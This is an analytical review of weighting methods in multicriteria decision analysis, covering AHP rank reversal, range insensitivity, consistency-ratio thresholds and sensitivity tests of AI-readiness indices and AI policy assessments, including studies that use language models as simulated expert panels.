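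The size of the failure depends on the method. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reviews earlier work, including von Nitzsch and Weber's 1993 finding that people were particularly insensitive to ranges with SMART, which gives the least important criterion 10 points and scores the others up from there. Fischer reported in 1995 that direct weighting, in which people assign numbers themselves, was insensitive too, while swing and trade-off weights followed the ranges better. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) list range insensitivity among the biases that are hard to correct. They advise analysts to make the ranges explicit, use swing or trade-off questions, and cross-check the results with a second method.

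Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared AHP with direct, SMART, swing and trade-off weighting in an experiment with 407 people, most of them students, recruited over the internet. Each participant named three jobs relevant to their situation and chose two to five criteria for judging them. After rating the jobs, participants weighted the criteria by all five methods in random order.

The researchers also varied the AHP questions, showing the range of each criterion to only some participants. Some participants used Saaty's scale from 1 to 9, while others used a "balanced" scale that has the same wording but gives most of the terms lower numbers. "Strongly more important", for example, means 5 on Saaty's scale and 2.33 on the balanced one. The table gives the average ratio between each participant's most important and second most important criterion.

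| AHP version | Participants | AHP | Direct | SMART | Swing | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9, ranges hidden | 97 | 3.76 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| 1 to 9, ranges shown | 93 | 3.93 | 1.31 | 1.65 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| Balanced, ranges hidden | 112 | 2.17 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Balanced, ranges shown | 92 | 2.44 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 1.56 |

In the first row, the same people gave their top criterion 1.45 times the weight of the next with swing weighting and 3.76 times with AHP. If there were only two criteria, the first would get 59% of the weight with swing weighting and 79% with AHP. Direct, swing and trade-off weighting gave statistically similar ratios. With five criteria, the largest ratio between any two averaged 3.5 with swing weighting and over 7 with AHP on Saaty's scale.

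Such differences mattered less for the final choice. All the methods picked the same best job for 69% of participants and gave the same complete ranking for 56%. Participants were also about equally satisfied with the results of each method. But there were only three jobs to rank. Also, an index that publishes percentages, or is used to advise a government on its largest shortfall, depends on the sizes of the weights as well as the ranking they produce.

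Showing participants the ranges made no detectable difference to their AHP weights. This is weaker evidence against stating ranges than it seems, because every participant saw the ranges elsewhere in the experiment and may have had them in mind even when the AHP questions omitted them. The researchers acknowledge that participants may equally have ignored the ranges throughout. The experiment did not change anyone's ranges, so it can't show whether their weights would have changed too.

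Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences mainly to the numbers that each method suggests. Participants chose "strongly more important" for 22% of comparisons on Saaty's scale and 18% on the balanced scale, although the phrase stands for a number less than half as large on the balanced scale. With swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. People seem to decide on an order and then space out whatever numbers are available. This is a problem for both AHP and swing weighting, which need genuine ratios. The researchers conclude that practitioners may use any of the methods, preferably more than one.

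No one knows the true weights for a person's choice of job, so the experiment cannot show that AHP's steeper weights are wrong. Tests with known answers give some reason to doubt AHP's weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite a 1989 study by Schoner and Wedley in which AHP was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART, and an experiment of their own in which the balanced scale was more accurate than Saaty's scale.

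The number assigned to a verbal judgment can even change the order of the criteria. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) shows this with an example from a NASA manual on the planned lunar Gateway station. Astronauts marked which of two living-space features was more important, without saying by how much, and in the manual each mark counts as a ratio of 2. For the first six features, the eigenvector then gives trash removal a weight of 0.163 and a room table 0.162. If each mark counts as 6, the table leads by 0.147 to 0.137. The geometric mean ties the two features at every value, and Mazurek and Calvo prove that it can never produce this kind of reversal. The example concerns a near tie, so it is mainly a reason to be cautious about small gaps between weights.

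### Rank reversal

The best-known objection to AHP concerns the effect of adding an option. In *On a Short-coming of Saaty's Method of Analytic Hierarchies*, Belton and Gear (1983) compared three options, A, B and C, on three equally important criteria, using perfectly consistent judgments. They then added a fourth option, D, an exact copy of B.

| | A | B | C | D (copy of B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
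| First criterion, relative strength | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Second criterion, relative strength | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third criterion, relative strength | 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Overall score without D | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | – |
| Overall score with D | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

B wins at first. After its copy arrives A wins, although nobody has changed a judgment about A, B or C.

The cause is the way standard AHP turns pairwise comparisons of options into scores. It divides each option's strength by the total for all options, so that the scores on each criterion sum to 1. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, point out that a new option changes this total and with it the unit to which the criterion's weight refers. Without D, the strengths add up to 11 on each of the first two criteria, so one unit of strength on either adds 1/33 to the overall score. With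 D, the totals are 20 and 12, so a unit adds 1/60 on the first criterion and 1/36 on the second. A unit on the first criterion, where B is strong, now counts only 60% as much as a unit on the second. The weights should have changed to reflect the new totals, as they should when an analyst alters the range of a criterion, but they stayed equal.

An analyst can correct the reversal by changing either the weights or how the options are scored. Wedley and Wijnmalen show that the analyst can multiply each weight by the factor by which its criterion's total grew, then rescale. Belton and Gear's weights then become 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, and B again beats A, by 0.32 to 0.31. Belton and Gear themselves proposed dividing each option's strength on a criterion by that of the best option instead of by the total. B then scores 0.70 and A 0.67, with or without D. This works as long as no new option beats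 the old best on any criterion, since that would change the divisor.

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, drew the broadest conclusion, that AHP's rankings are "arbitrary". Dyer traced the fault to Saaty's independence axiom, which assumes that people can set the weights at a higher level of the hierarchy without considering the levels below. Nearly every published use of AHP to rank options had relied on this assumption. To correct the problem, Dyer proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, the framework of Keeney and Raiffa.

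Saaty replied that ranks sometimes ought to reverse. His main example, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, is a woman choosing between two hats. She slightly prefers hat A until the shop assistant brings out another hat identical to it. Now she might meet someone wearing the same hat, so she buys B. In Saaty's figures, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4 before the copy appears, but afterwards B scores 0.51 and the two identical hats score 0.24 each.

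The behaviour is reasonable, but Saaty's example depends on a changed judgment. The two hats start out equal on rareness, and after the copy arrives B is judged six times as good as A. A method with fixed scales would also reverse the ranking given that new information. Belton and Gear's reversal needs no new information about the original options.

Another of Saaty's examples, which he credits to Forman, is a better answer to this. A company values Jack above Susan because only he has computer skills, although she is better at everything else. It then hires John, who has similar skills but is not as good as Jack, and now values Susan above Jack. The number of people who share a strength affects what the strength is worth in this example, and dividing by the total roughly captures that. The defence therefore holds where scarcity matters, but it has little force for a readiness index, because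 Greek mobile internet doesn't become less useful to self-driving cars when Portugal's improves.

Harker and Vargas (1987), in *The Theory of Ratio Scale Estimation*, defended the foundations of AHP with proofs and examples. They argued that where the importance of criteria depends on the options, an ordinary hierarchy is the wrong model, and the analyst should use Saaty's "supermatrix", which lets the options influence the weights. Their argument preserves the theory, but it implies that the ordinary procedure can mislead in such cases. Pérez (1995), in *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, seems right to argue that rank reversal does not by itself invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations that suit it.

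### Fixed scales in the Greek index

Adding a copy of a country cannot reverse any ranks in an index built like the Greek one. Each country's total depends only on its own grades and the weights, so the copy gets the same total as the original and the other totals don't change. Saaty makes the same point about scoring against standards set in advance. Belton and Gear's objection therefore does not apply to Mylonas and colleagues.

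Where a grade depends on an international ranking, the standard is not entirely fixed, because the cutoffs can shift with the number of countries ranked. If the rankings were cut into fifths, Greece, at 57th of 140 for consumers' adoption of technology, just misses a higher grade. Adding three countries below it would then raise its score from 0.50 to 0.75, even if nothing changed in Greece.

Fixed scales also don't prevent the ranking from changing when the analyst drops a criterion. Wedley and Wijnmalen discuss an example by Finan and Hurley in which two options score the same on one criterion, so it should not affect which of them wins. The second option leads by 0.523 to 0.477. When the analyst removes the criterion and shares its weight among the others in the same category, the first option leads by 0.51 to 0.49. The category keeps its full weight, which now falls entirely on two criteria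 that together favour the first option. Spreading the lost weight over all the remaining criteria, in proportion to their aggregated weights, would have preserved the order.

Mylonas and colleagues dropped four criteria and redistributed their weight within categories, which can cause this reversal. They scored only Greece, so they had no ranking to reverse, but they plan to compare Greece with leading countries such as the Netherlands.

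The objection about ranges applies fully to the Greek index, because its scales are fixed but nobody has said what the top grade means. The ranges in KPMG's index are defined but can change. Each scale runs from the lowest country to the highest, so anyone with the data can work out how much a percentage point of electric-car sales adds to a country's score. But if a country with a higher share than any other joins the index, each percentage point adds less, and two countries already in the index can swap ranks.

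## The case for documented expert judgment with sensitivity tests

Many people who use AHP in policy work claim less for it than Saaty did, and worry less about ranges than decision analysts do. In their view, the weights record what a particular panel considered important, in a form that others can inspect, and need not measure anything that exists apart from the panel. They consider the weights good enough if the conclusion holds in a sensitivity test, which repeats the calculation with reasonable changes to the weights or the method.

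Proponents argue that weights should be in the open because every overall score depends on them. If a ministry records who chose its weights and how, an opponent can change them and recalculate, which is impossible when officials weigh the same considerations in their heads. Pevcin, Debelak and Hržica (2026) similarly argue in *Validating an AHP-based decision-support framework for AI adoption in public administration* that expert knowledge does not validate itself and that its value depends on disciplined, transparent procedures.

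The practical defence of expert weights is strongest when a panel's rough priorities settle the conclusion and the exact numbers do not matter. If the conclusion holds under any weights, critics can say that the panel was unnecessary, and if it depends on the exact weights, they can ask why the chosen ones are right, which revives the dispute between Saaty and the decision analysts. Anyone can check which case applies if the study publishes its weights and scores, but the test must vary the weights by as much as they are uncertain.

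### AI readiness in Slovenian municipalities

In *A Dual-Level Model of AI Readiness in the Public Sector*, Hržica, Debelak and Pevcin (2025) built a framework for judging whether a public body is ready to adopt AI. Its 13 criteria come from two established theories of technology adoption, one about organisations and their surroundings and the other about individual users. An organisation answers "yes" (1), "partially" (0.5) or "no" (0) on each criterion. The weighted sum of these scores places the organisation in one of five readiness levels, each 20 percentage points wide.

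The weights came from 29 employees of Slovenian municipalities. The paper calls them managers, though only about a fifth held a leadership role. Ten people in one small municipality answered first, in April 2025, and commented on the questionnaire. Another 19, from four other municipalities, completed a revised version by June.

| Category | Criteria | Category weight, first round | Category weight, second round |
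|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 4 | 18.5% | 18.0% |
| Organisation | 5 | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| Environment | 2 | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| Individual readiness | 2 | 36.6% | 32.3% |

Voluntariness of use had the highest aggregated weight in both rounds, with 25.0% in the first and 20.0% in the second. Social influence and the intention to use AI followed with about 12% each. The perceived direct benefits of AI had the lowest weight both times, at less than 4%.

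Hržica and colleagues excluded any respondent whose inconsistency ratio was 10% or more. The combined matrices for the four categories had ratios of 2.4% and 0.4% in the two rounds. The ratio was zero for the criteria within environment and within individual readiness because each of these categories has only two criteria, and a single comparison can't be inconsistent. These zeros are therefore not evidence of perfect alignment, which is how Hržica and colleagues interpret them.

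The authors also raised and lowered the local weights by 10%. They give no figures for this test, but state that minor changes do not move organisations between readiness levels. Between their first and second rounds, however, 11 of the 13 local weights changed by more than 10%, and the local weight of "the state and the citizens" rose from 29% to 38%. A 10% test is too narrow to cover such differences between groups of municipal employees. The three criteria with the largest weights still stayed the same, which is some evidence that the broad priorities are not specific to one town hall.

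Because the paper publishes its weights and the statements behind each criterion, readers can also disagree with particular choices. Voluntariness, for example, covers four statements: the municipality has no legal duty to use AI, its work does not necessarily require AI, supervisors expect it to use AI, and employees use AI voluntarily. The statement about supervisors seems to indicate less voluntariness, while the other three indicate more, and it is not obvious why a municipality that doesn't need AI should be readier for it. At least a fifth of the total score depends on this criterion. The paper's conclusion also lists top-management support and perceived usefulness among the most influential criteria, although leadership ranked seventh in the second round and perceived benefits ranked last.

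### What the 2026 validation tested

For the validation, Pevcin and colleagues collected comparisons from 59 experts and combined them into group matrices, which all had inconsistency ratios below 10%. A separate panel of 11 policymakers and 14 academics reviewed the framework. They found the criteria relevant and complete, the statements clear, and the results useful for identifying gaps.

The researchers then ranked eight organisations, three real and five invented, by five methods:

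- a weighted sum, as in the Greek index
- a weighted product, which multiplies the scores so that one very low score does more damage
- WASPAS, which in this study gives equal shares to the sum and the product
- TOPSIS, which ranks each organisation by its distance from an ideal profile and from the worst one
- DEX, which sorts organisations into classes by verbal rules

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.97. The three real organisations appeared in the same order under every method. The coefficient is flattered, however, by two of the invented organisations, one with "yes" on every criterion and one with "no" on every criterion, which any sensible method will put at or near the top and bottom. Recalculated for only the three organisations that changed places, it is 0.33. (These are the hardest cases,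 so 0.33 is no fairer as a summary of the whole.)

All five methods used the same AHP weights, which the paper does not print. The exercise therefore tests how the scores are combined, not what the experts judged to be important. Pevcin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave alternative weights to future research. They do print all the scores of the three organisations that changed places, so it is possible to try other weights. One of the three is real, and the other two are invented profiles, one with "maybe" throughout and one with a mixture of answers. In the table below, only the third row comes from the paper. The others are new calculations from the published scores and weights.

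| Weights | Real organisation | "Maybe" throughout | Mixed profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first round (10 people) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2025, second round (19 people) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2026 (59 people) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Equal weights on all 13 criteria | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The real organisation ranks first under each of the three panels' weights but last under equal weights. Much of the difference comes from voluntariness, on which it scored "yes" and the mixed profile "no". Supporters of AHP can cite the agreement among three panels that were asked separately, but that agreement depends on a criterion whose meaning is doubtful, and the validation did not test the weights.

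### Choosing an AI strategy

In *It's time for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadzovic, Becirspahic and Mrdovic used AHP for a regulatory impact assessment, in which governments compare the likely effects of different rules before adopting one. Their first panel consisted of civil servants from developing countries who attended an AI training course in South Korea in October 2022. The panel apparently had ten members, since the paper divides the summed answers by ten.

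The panel compared eight areas of AI policy in 28 pairs. Inclusion and social well-being received the highest weight (0.164), followed by skills and ethical standards (0.138 each), talent development (0.136), scientific research (0.126), data and digital infrastructure (0.111), industrialisation (0.102) and the use of AI in government (0.085). These weights were then applied to four possible national strategies. The last column of the table shows the results recalculated with equal weights.

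| Strategy | Total, panel's weights | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Focus on industrialisation | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Focus on science, education and skills | 0.315 | 0.313 |
| Focus on inclusion and well-being | 0.326 | 0.325 |

The panel's judgments changed no total by as much as half a percentage point. The ranking comes almost entirely from the scores of the four strategies, which are always 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in some order. The authors assigned these scores themselves, and the questionnaire did not ask about them. They gave the inclusion strategy the top score for inclusion, as expected, but also for data and digital infrastructure. If the inclusion and science strategies swapped scores on infrastructure alone, the science strategy would win by 0.337 to 0.303. Moving three percentage points of weight from ethical standards to skills would also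 reverse the top two. The inclusion strategy still comes first with equal weights, but a lead of 0.011 is too small to support the paper's statement that civil servants prefer it, especially as nobody asked them about the strategies.

As a check on its weights, the paper reports an inconsistency ratio of 9.9%, just under the usual limit. The correct ratio is about 6%, so the panel was more consistent than this suggests. To estimate λmax, an analyst multiplies each entry in a row by the weight of the item in that column, adds the products and divides by the row item's own weight. Hadzovic and colleagues instead multiplied every entry by the row item's own weight and then divided by that same weight, which returns the sum of the row. Readers can find the mistake only because the paper shows every step, which is a modest point in favour of documentation.

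A second panel, of 24 participants at a digital summit in Sarajevo in October 2023, compared eight priorities for regulating AI. After several failed attempts to reach an acceptable consistency ratio, the authors rejected five questionnaires, concluding that people had filled them in at random. With the remaining 19, a centralised AI regulator scored 0.345 and delegation to existing regulators 0.274. This ranking is very robust to changes in the weights, because the centralised regulator scores higher on six criteria and lower only on the free development of the AI market and on gradual regulation. Delegation could overtake it only if these two criteria had more than half the total weight, and the panel gave them 15%. But the authors again assigned the scores themselves, so a different view of what a central regulator would achieve could still change the result.

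### Nominal weight and actual influence

A criterion's published, or nominal, weight does not show how much it affects a ranking. The gap between two options with scores *s* and *t* is

gap = *w*₁(*s*₁ − *t*₁) + *w*₂(*s*₂ − *t*₂) + … + *w*ₙ(*s*ₙ − *t*ₙ)

A criterion on which the two options score the same adds nothing to the difference between their totals, whatever its weight. The table applies this to the top two strategies in the 2022 exercise. A positive difference favours the inclusion strategy.

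| Criterion | Weight | Difference in scores | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and social well-being | 0.164 | +0.1 | +0.016 |
| Skills and the future of work | 0.138 | −0.2 | −0.028 |
| Ethical AI standards | 0.138 | +0.2 | +0.028 |
| AI talent development | 0.136 | −0.1 | −0.014 |
| Scientific research | 0.126 | −0.1 | −0.013 |
| Data and digital infrastructure | 0.111 | +0.2 | +0.022 |
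| Industrialisation | 0.102 | −0.1 | −0.010 |
| AI in government | 0.085 | +0.1 | +0.009 |

Inclusion has the greatest weight but contributes less to the gap than data infrastructure, which ranks sixth by weight. In a more extreme case from the Slovenian validation, the three organisations that changed places all score "maybe" on technology, readiness for change, social influence and the intention to use AI. These four criteria hold 37% of the total weight in the second round of 2025, yet they cannot affect the organisations' order in a weighted sum.

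When many countries are ranked, a criterion's influence depends on how widely their scores on it are spread, as well as on its weight. If criteria are uncorrelated, each one contributes its squared weight times the variance of its scores to the variance of the index. If two such criteria have the same weight but their scores have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, the first contributes nine times as much as the second. Positive correlation between criteria increases the variance further, so several criteria with small weights that measure nearly the same thing can together dominate a ranking. KPMG's scoring from the lowest country to the highest does not prevent differences in spread, because one country far ahead of the rest can leave the others bunched near 0.

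The same applies to the comparison that Mylonas and colleagues plan between Greece and other countries. Greece scores 0 on industry investment, their heaviest criterion, which would account for 0.122 of the gap with a country that had full marks on it. If the other country also had no such investors, criteria with much smaller weights would determine the order.

### Language models as expert panels

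Some researchers have replaced the human panel with a language model. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare cyber ranges, which are simulated environments where people practise defending computer systems. Convening experts would have taken a lot of time and effort, so the researchers used a single prompt to ask ChatGPT 5 to play four roles: a designer of cyber ranges, a security engineer for industrial systems, a training coordinator and an operations manager. They also asked it to compare ten criteria in pairs, give its reasoning, verify that the inconsistency ratio was below 10% and report the weights.

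Realism received a weight of 0.317, security 0.254 and training effectiveness 0.130. Cost came last with 0.016. The reported inconsistency ratio was 6.9%.

That ratio is very little evidence of expertise. The prompt required a ratio below 10% to finish the task, and the researchers' procedure sends any matrix above the limit back for revision. The four roles also produced one joint matrix instead of judging independently, so there is no disagreement between them to examine. A more capable model might well make better judgments, but the ratio would not be evidence of that, because foolish priorities can be as consistent as sensible ones.

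*Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) provides an even clearer case. Its language model scores texts, such as Amazon reviews, on each criterion from 1 to 5, but does not compare the criteria with each other. The researchers then measure how strongly the scores on each criterion differ between two groups of texts, for instance those with many and few votes from readers. A formula turns these measurements into a comparison matrix, which, according to the paper, "enforces consistency by design". A matrix built from one number per criterion has little room for conflict. For example, if three criteria have the values 6, 3 and 1, the ratios between them are 2, 3 and 6, which are consistent because 2 × 3 is 6, and the ratios between three random positive numbers would be just as consistent.

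Unlike Kampourakis and colleagues, Bang and colleagues can check their weights externally, by comparing the resulting scores with readers' votes or with a diagnosis of depression. Such a check is rarely available for policy priorities. The closest substitute would be to compare the model's matrix with those of human specialists and to repeat the exercise with different prompts and models, which Kampourakis and colleagues have not yet done. They describe their weights as illustrative until human experts confirm them, and accept that adding a compliance auditor to the simulated panel, for example, would probably change the weights.

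The weights determine which of the paper's two example platforms ranks first. PowerCyber, a test system for electricity grids with real industrial hardware, scores 3.28 out of 5, and ENIGMA, which simulates the internal network of a vehicle, scores 2.65. The weights and scores printed in the paper actually give 3.09 for PowerCyber, but the order stays the same. Under equal weights, ENIGMA leads by 2.9 to 2.4. PowerCyber stays ahead as long as realism and security together hold more than 45% of the weight and the other eight weights keep their proportions. In the paper, the two criteria hold 57%. Many specialists in critical infrastructure might accept that they deserve more than 45%. The paper would be more convincing if it reported some specialists' views on this threshold, which would have taken them far less time to give than 45 paired comparisons.

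### Assessments that do not ask a panel for weights

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, treat weights as settings to vary. They look for combinations of policies against harms from generative AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had proposed 31 measures against that harm, which allow more than two billion combinations. Each combination gets a score:

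score = α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

To estimate the reduction in harm, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force, and a model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is before and after. The researchers aligned these ratings with earlier ones by members of the public, but they measure perceived rather than actual harm. The researchers rated the costs themselves, with moderate agreement, and took public support from people's ratings of each measure.

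When the three components have equal weight, the search selects only a few cheap and popular measures, but it selects a long and varied list when harm reduction has priority. Barnett and colleagues present these results for deliberation and let policymakers decide how to balance the components. This is more open than a single set of weights from a panel, because readers can see what each set of priorities would lead to. The results still depend partly on the researchers' judgment, because they fixed the weights within the harm component at 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for the number of people affected.

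A Policy Delphi does not produce an overall score. It surveys experts in several rounds to map their disagreements and the reasons for them, whereas an ordinary Delphi study seeks consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a Policy Delphi in 2024 to ask 29 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives about European AI governance. The experts rated proposals separately for desirability and probability, and explained their answers in writing. They considered some policies, such as greater citizen participation, desirable but unlikely, a difference that a single importance weight would have hidden.

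In the first round, Ojanen and colleagues also asked respondents to rank options. Respondents said that some of these questions were difficult and that many of the options seemed equally important to them, so the second round left out rankings. AHP asks for ratios, which are harder to give than ranks unless the options are tied. The comments come from one small survey, but they are a reason to ask a panel whether its priorities are as precise as its weights. A ministry cannot learn from a Policy Delphi how one country compares with another, because readers have to combine the answers themselves.

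### Testing the Greek index

Mylonas and colleagues ran no sensitivity test, but their tables contain all the data needed for one. The figures in this subsection are new calculations from those tables, based on the assumption that the label goes to the nearest grade. This puts the boundary between "low" (0.25) and "moderate" (0.50) at 37.5%.

| Weights | Greece's index | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
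| Published weights | 32.2% | Low |
| Technology and innovation cut by a tenth, other categories raised in proportion | 33.6% | Low |
| Equal weights on the 23 scored criteria | 35.9% | Low |
| Equal categories, equal criteria within each (KPMG's scheme) | 36.7% | Low |
| Equal categories, experts' local weights | 38.2% | Moderate |

The label stays the same under three of the four changes and narrowly changes under the last. If the other categories keep their proportions, the index passes 37.5% once technology and innovation falls below 26% of the weight, compared with the published 40.8%. A test that varied the largest category weight by only 10%, like the one in the Slovenian study, would have missed this.

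Whatever the category weights, Greece's index stays between 12% and 52%, its lowest and highest category results, because it is a weighted average of the category results. It therefore can't reach "high" readiness unless the local weights or the scores change. If all possible sets of four category weights were equally likely, about 60% of them would put Greece nearer "moderate" than "low".

However, the panel's ranking of the four categories is enough to support the label "low" in nearly every case, even if the experts' ratios are inaccurate. Suppose a critic rejects all the ratios but agrees that technology and innovation matters most, followed by policy, consumer acceptance and infrastructure. The index then can't exceed 38.2%, the figure for equally weighted categories, and it can pass 37.5% only if technology and innovation gets less than 27% of the weight, barely more than an equal share.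 The practical defence therefore needs agreement only on the order of the categories.

The finding that technology and innovation is Greece's weakest category does not depend on the weights. Greece scores at most 0.25 on every criterion in that category and at least 0.25 on every other criterion, so no other category can have a lower result. The claim that technology and innovation accounts for the largest part of Greece's shortfall does depend on the weights, but it holds as long as the category has more than about 21% of the total weight and the other categories' weights stay in the same proportion to one another.

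The scores deserve the same scrutiny as the weights. If each of the six technology grades were one step too low, the correct index would be 42%, a bigger change than any in the table. Several of these grades are based on quick searches, such as the single query used to grade patents.

A different panel might also rank the criteria in a different order. Mylonas and colleagues suggest that future studies include people from other disciplines and backgrounds, so that the results can serve particular audiences such as policymakers or manufacturers. A panel of road engineers might put infrastructure first. If it only swapped the weights of infrastructure and technology, Greece's index would be 42%, and its label would be "moderate".

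## What an inconsistency ratio below 10% shows

Mylonas and colleagues defend their weights partly by pointing out that the inconsistency ratio stayed below 10% in all five AHP sessions. The ratio measures how much an expert's answers conflict with one another. The strength of this defense depends on how much conflict the 10% limit allows and which errors cause no conflict.

### From λmax to the ratio

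If an expert's judgments agree perfectly, λmax equals the number of items, *n*, and any conflict makes it larger. The consistency index averages the excess over the matrix's other *n* − 1 eigenvalues:

CI = (λmax − *n*)/(*n* − 1)

In the worked example, the expert judged A to be 3 times as important as B and 8 times as important as C, and B to be 6 times as important as C. These judgments give a λmax of 3.0735, so CI is 0.0735/2 = 0.0368.

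To give this number a meaning, Saaty compared it with the result for random answers. The analyst draws each judgment above the diagonal at random from the 17 values on the scale, 1/9 to 9, fills in the reciprocals and computes CI. The average over many such matrices is the random index, RI, and

CR = CI/RI

A CR of 0% means no conflict, and random answers average 100%.

Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, list RI values from Saaty's books: 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.41 for eight. Other authors have published slightly different values because, as *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) explains, they simulated the matrices differently or generated more of them. Abastante and colleagues describe an RI computed from only 500 random matrices. The RI for three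 items can be calculated without simulation, since there are only 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 possible matrices. Their average CI is 0.524, so the usual 0.58 is about 10% too high.

The worked matrix therefore has a CR of 6.3% with the traditional RI and 7.0% with the exact one. Alonso and Lamata instead fitted a straight line to simulated results. *R&D Evaluation Methodology Based on Group-AHP with Uncertainty* (Garinei, Piccioni and colleagues, 2021) gives the resulting limit as λmax < 1.17699*n* − 0.43513. For three items this limit is 3.096, which gives the worked matrix a CR of 7.7%. On all three calculations, the matrix passes the 10% rule but fails the stricter 5% limit that Saaty later set for matrices of this size.

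With three items, CR depends only on the ratio between the direct comparison of A with C and the indirect one through B. In the example these are 8 and 18, which differ by a factor of 2.25. The factor can be as high as about 2.6 under a 10% limit and about 2 under a 5% limit. If an expert says that A is worth 2 Bs and B is worth 2 Cs, which implies that A is worth 4 Cs, the expert can give any whole number from 2 to 9 for A against C and still pass the 10% rule. Of the 4,913 possible matrices, 21% pass, which is also the chance that someone answering the three questions at random would pass.

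### Where the 10% comes from

Saaty first suggested a limit of 0.1 for CI itself, then applied it to CR instead after introducing the random index. Obata and Shiraishi write that the original threshold had no theoretical basis. Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008), in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, quote Saaty's 1980 book, "a consistency ratio of 0.10 or less is considered acceptable". In 1990, Saaty described the limit as "carefully specified to be about 10% or less" and advised people with higher ratios to try to improve their consistency.

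The usual justification for the 10% limit is based on orders of magnitude. *What is the impact of inconsistency*, a help page from Decision Lens, which sells AHP software, argues that changing a number between 1 and 10 by a whole unit makes it a different number, while changing it by a hundredth is negligible. A change of a tenth is noticeable but leaves the number recognisable. By this reasoning, inconsistency should be about a tenth as important as consistency. The help pages for Comparion, another AHP program, credit the argument to Saaty. On this view, a much lower limit would be undesirable because people who learn something new have to rearrange their preferences and become inconsistent for a while.

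The order-of-magnitude argument is difficult to sustain because a CR of 10% corresponds to changes of more than a tenth in the judgments. For small conflicts, λmax − *n* grows with the square of the departures, so moderate conflicts produce small ratios. If each of three judgments differs by 10% from the ratio of the final weights, CR is only 0.9%. At a CR of 10%, each judgment is off by 38%. Applying the order-of-magnitude argument to the judgments themselves would give a limit near 1% for three items, and lower still for larger matrices.

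Saaty's 1990 paper also cites a statistical result by Vargas. If an expert's judgments vary randomly according to gamma distributions, a CR within 10% is enough for the weights to follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for shares that sum to 1. This makes it easier to calculate how much the weights would vary if the expert answered again. The result depends on the gamma assumption and doesn't make the weights more accurate.

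Lower limits for small matrices came later. Decision Lens recommends a CR below 5% for three items, below 9% for four, and not much above 10% for more than four. The lower limits make sense because three random answers can easily pass the 10% limit, although the order-of-magnitude argument gives no reason for the limit to change with matrix size.

### Other indices

The geometric consistency index (GCI) goes with weights from row geometric means. In the formula that Garinei and colleagues use, it is

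GCI = 2/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) × the sum of squared misses that Williams and Crawford minimise

An expert makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, which is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 more than the analyst needs to estimate the *n* − 1 independent weights. GCI divides the sum of the squared residuals by this number of extra judgments, so it estimates the error variance of a single judgment. For the worked matrix it is 0.22, which corresponds to a typical error by a factor of 1.6. This factor is easier to understand than a percentage of randomness, but the estimate is very rough because the matrix has only one extra judgment.

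Koczkodaj's index is the highest inconsistency in any group of three items, or triad, rather than an average. A triad's inconsistency is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two values, the direct judgment and the product of the two indirect ones. In the worked example, the index is 1 − 8/18 = 0.56. This is well above the limit of 1/3 that *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) attributes to Koczkodaj.

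| Measure | Worked matrix | Limit | Largest gap allowed between direct and indirect comparison, three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR, general rule | 7.0% | 10% | factor of 2.6 |
| CR, rule for three items | 7.0% | 5% | factor of 2.0 |
| GCI, at the value equivalent to a CR of 10% | 0.22 | 0.31 | factor of 2.6 |
| Koczkodaj's index | 0.56 | 0.33 | factor of 1.5 |

Koczkodaj's index is useful in practice because it identifies the three judgments that clash most. It is also much stricter than the 10% rule. Its limit equals a CR of 1.7% for three items, and a matrix of eight criteria fails if any one of its 56 triads exceeds the limit.

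Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), in *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, derive formulas for the chance that a random matrix passes Koczkodaj's test. In their simplest case, three judgments all favour the same order of items but have random sizes, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of an index no higher than ε is then

*P* = ε + ((1 − ε)/2) ln(1 − ε)

At a limit of 1/3, this is 20%. Such formulas could give a limit a definite meaning, namely the share of careless answers it lets through. Rutka and Smarzewski also propose adjusting the limit to the number of experts.

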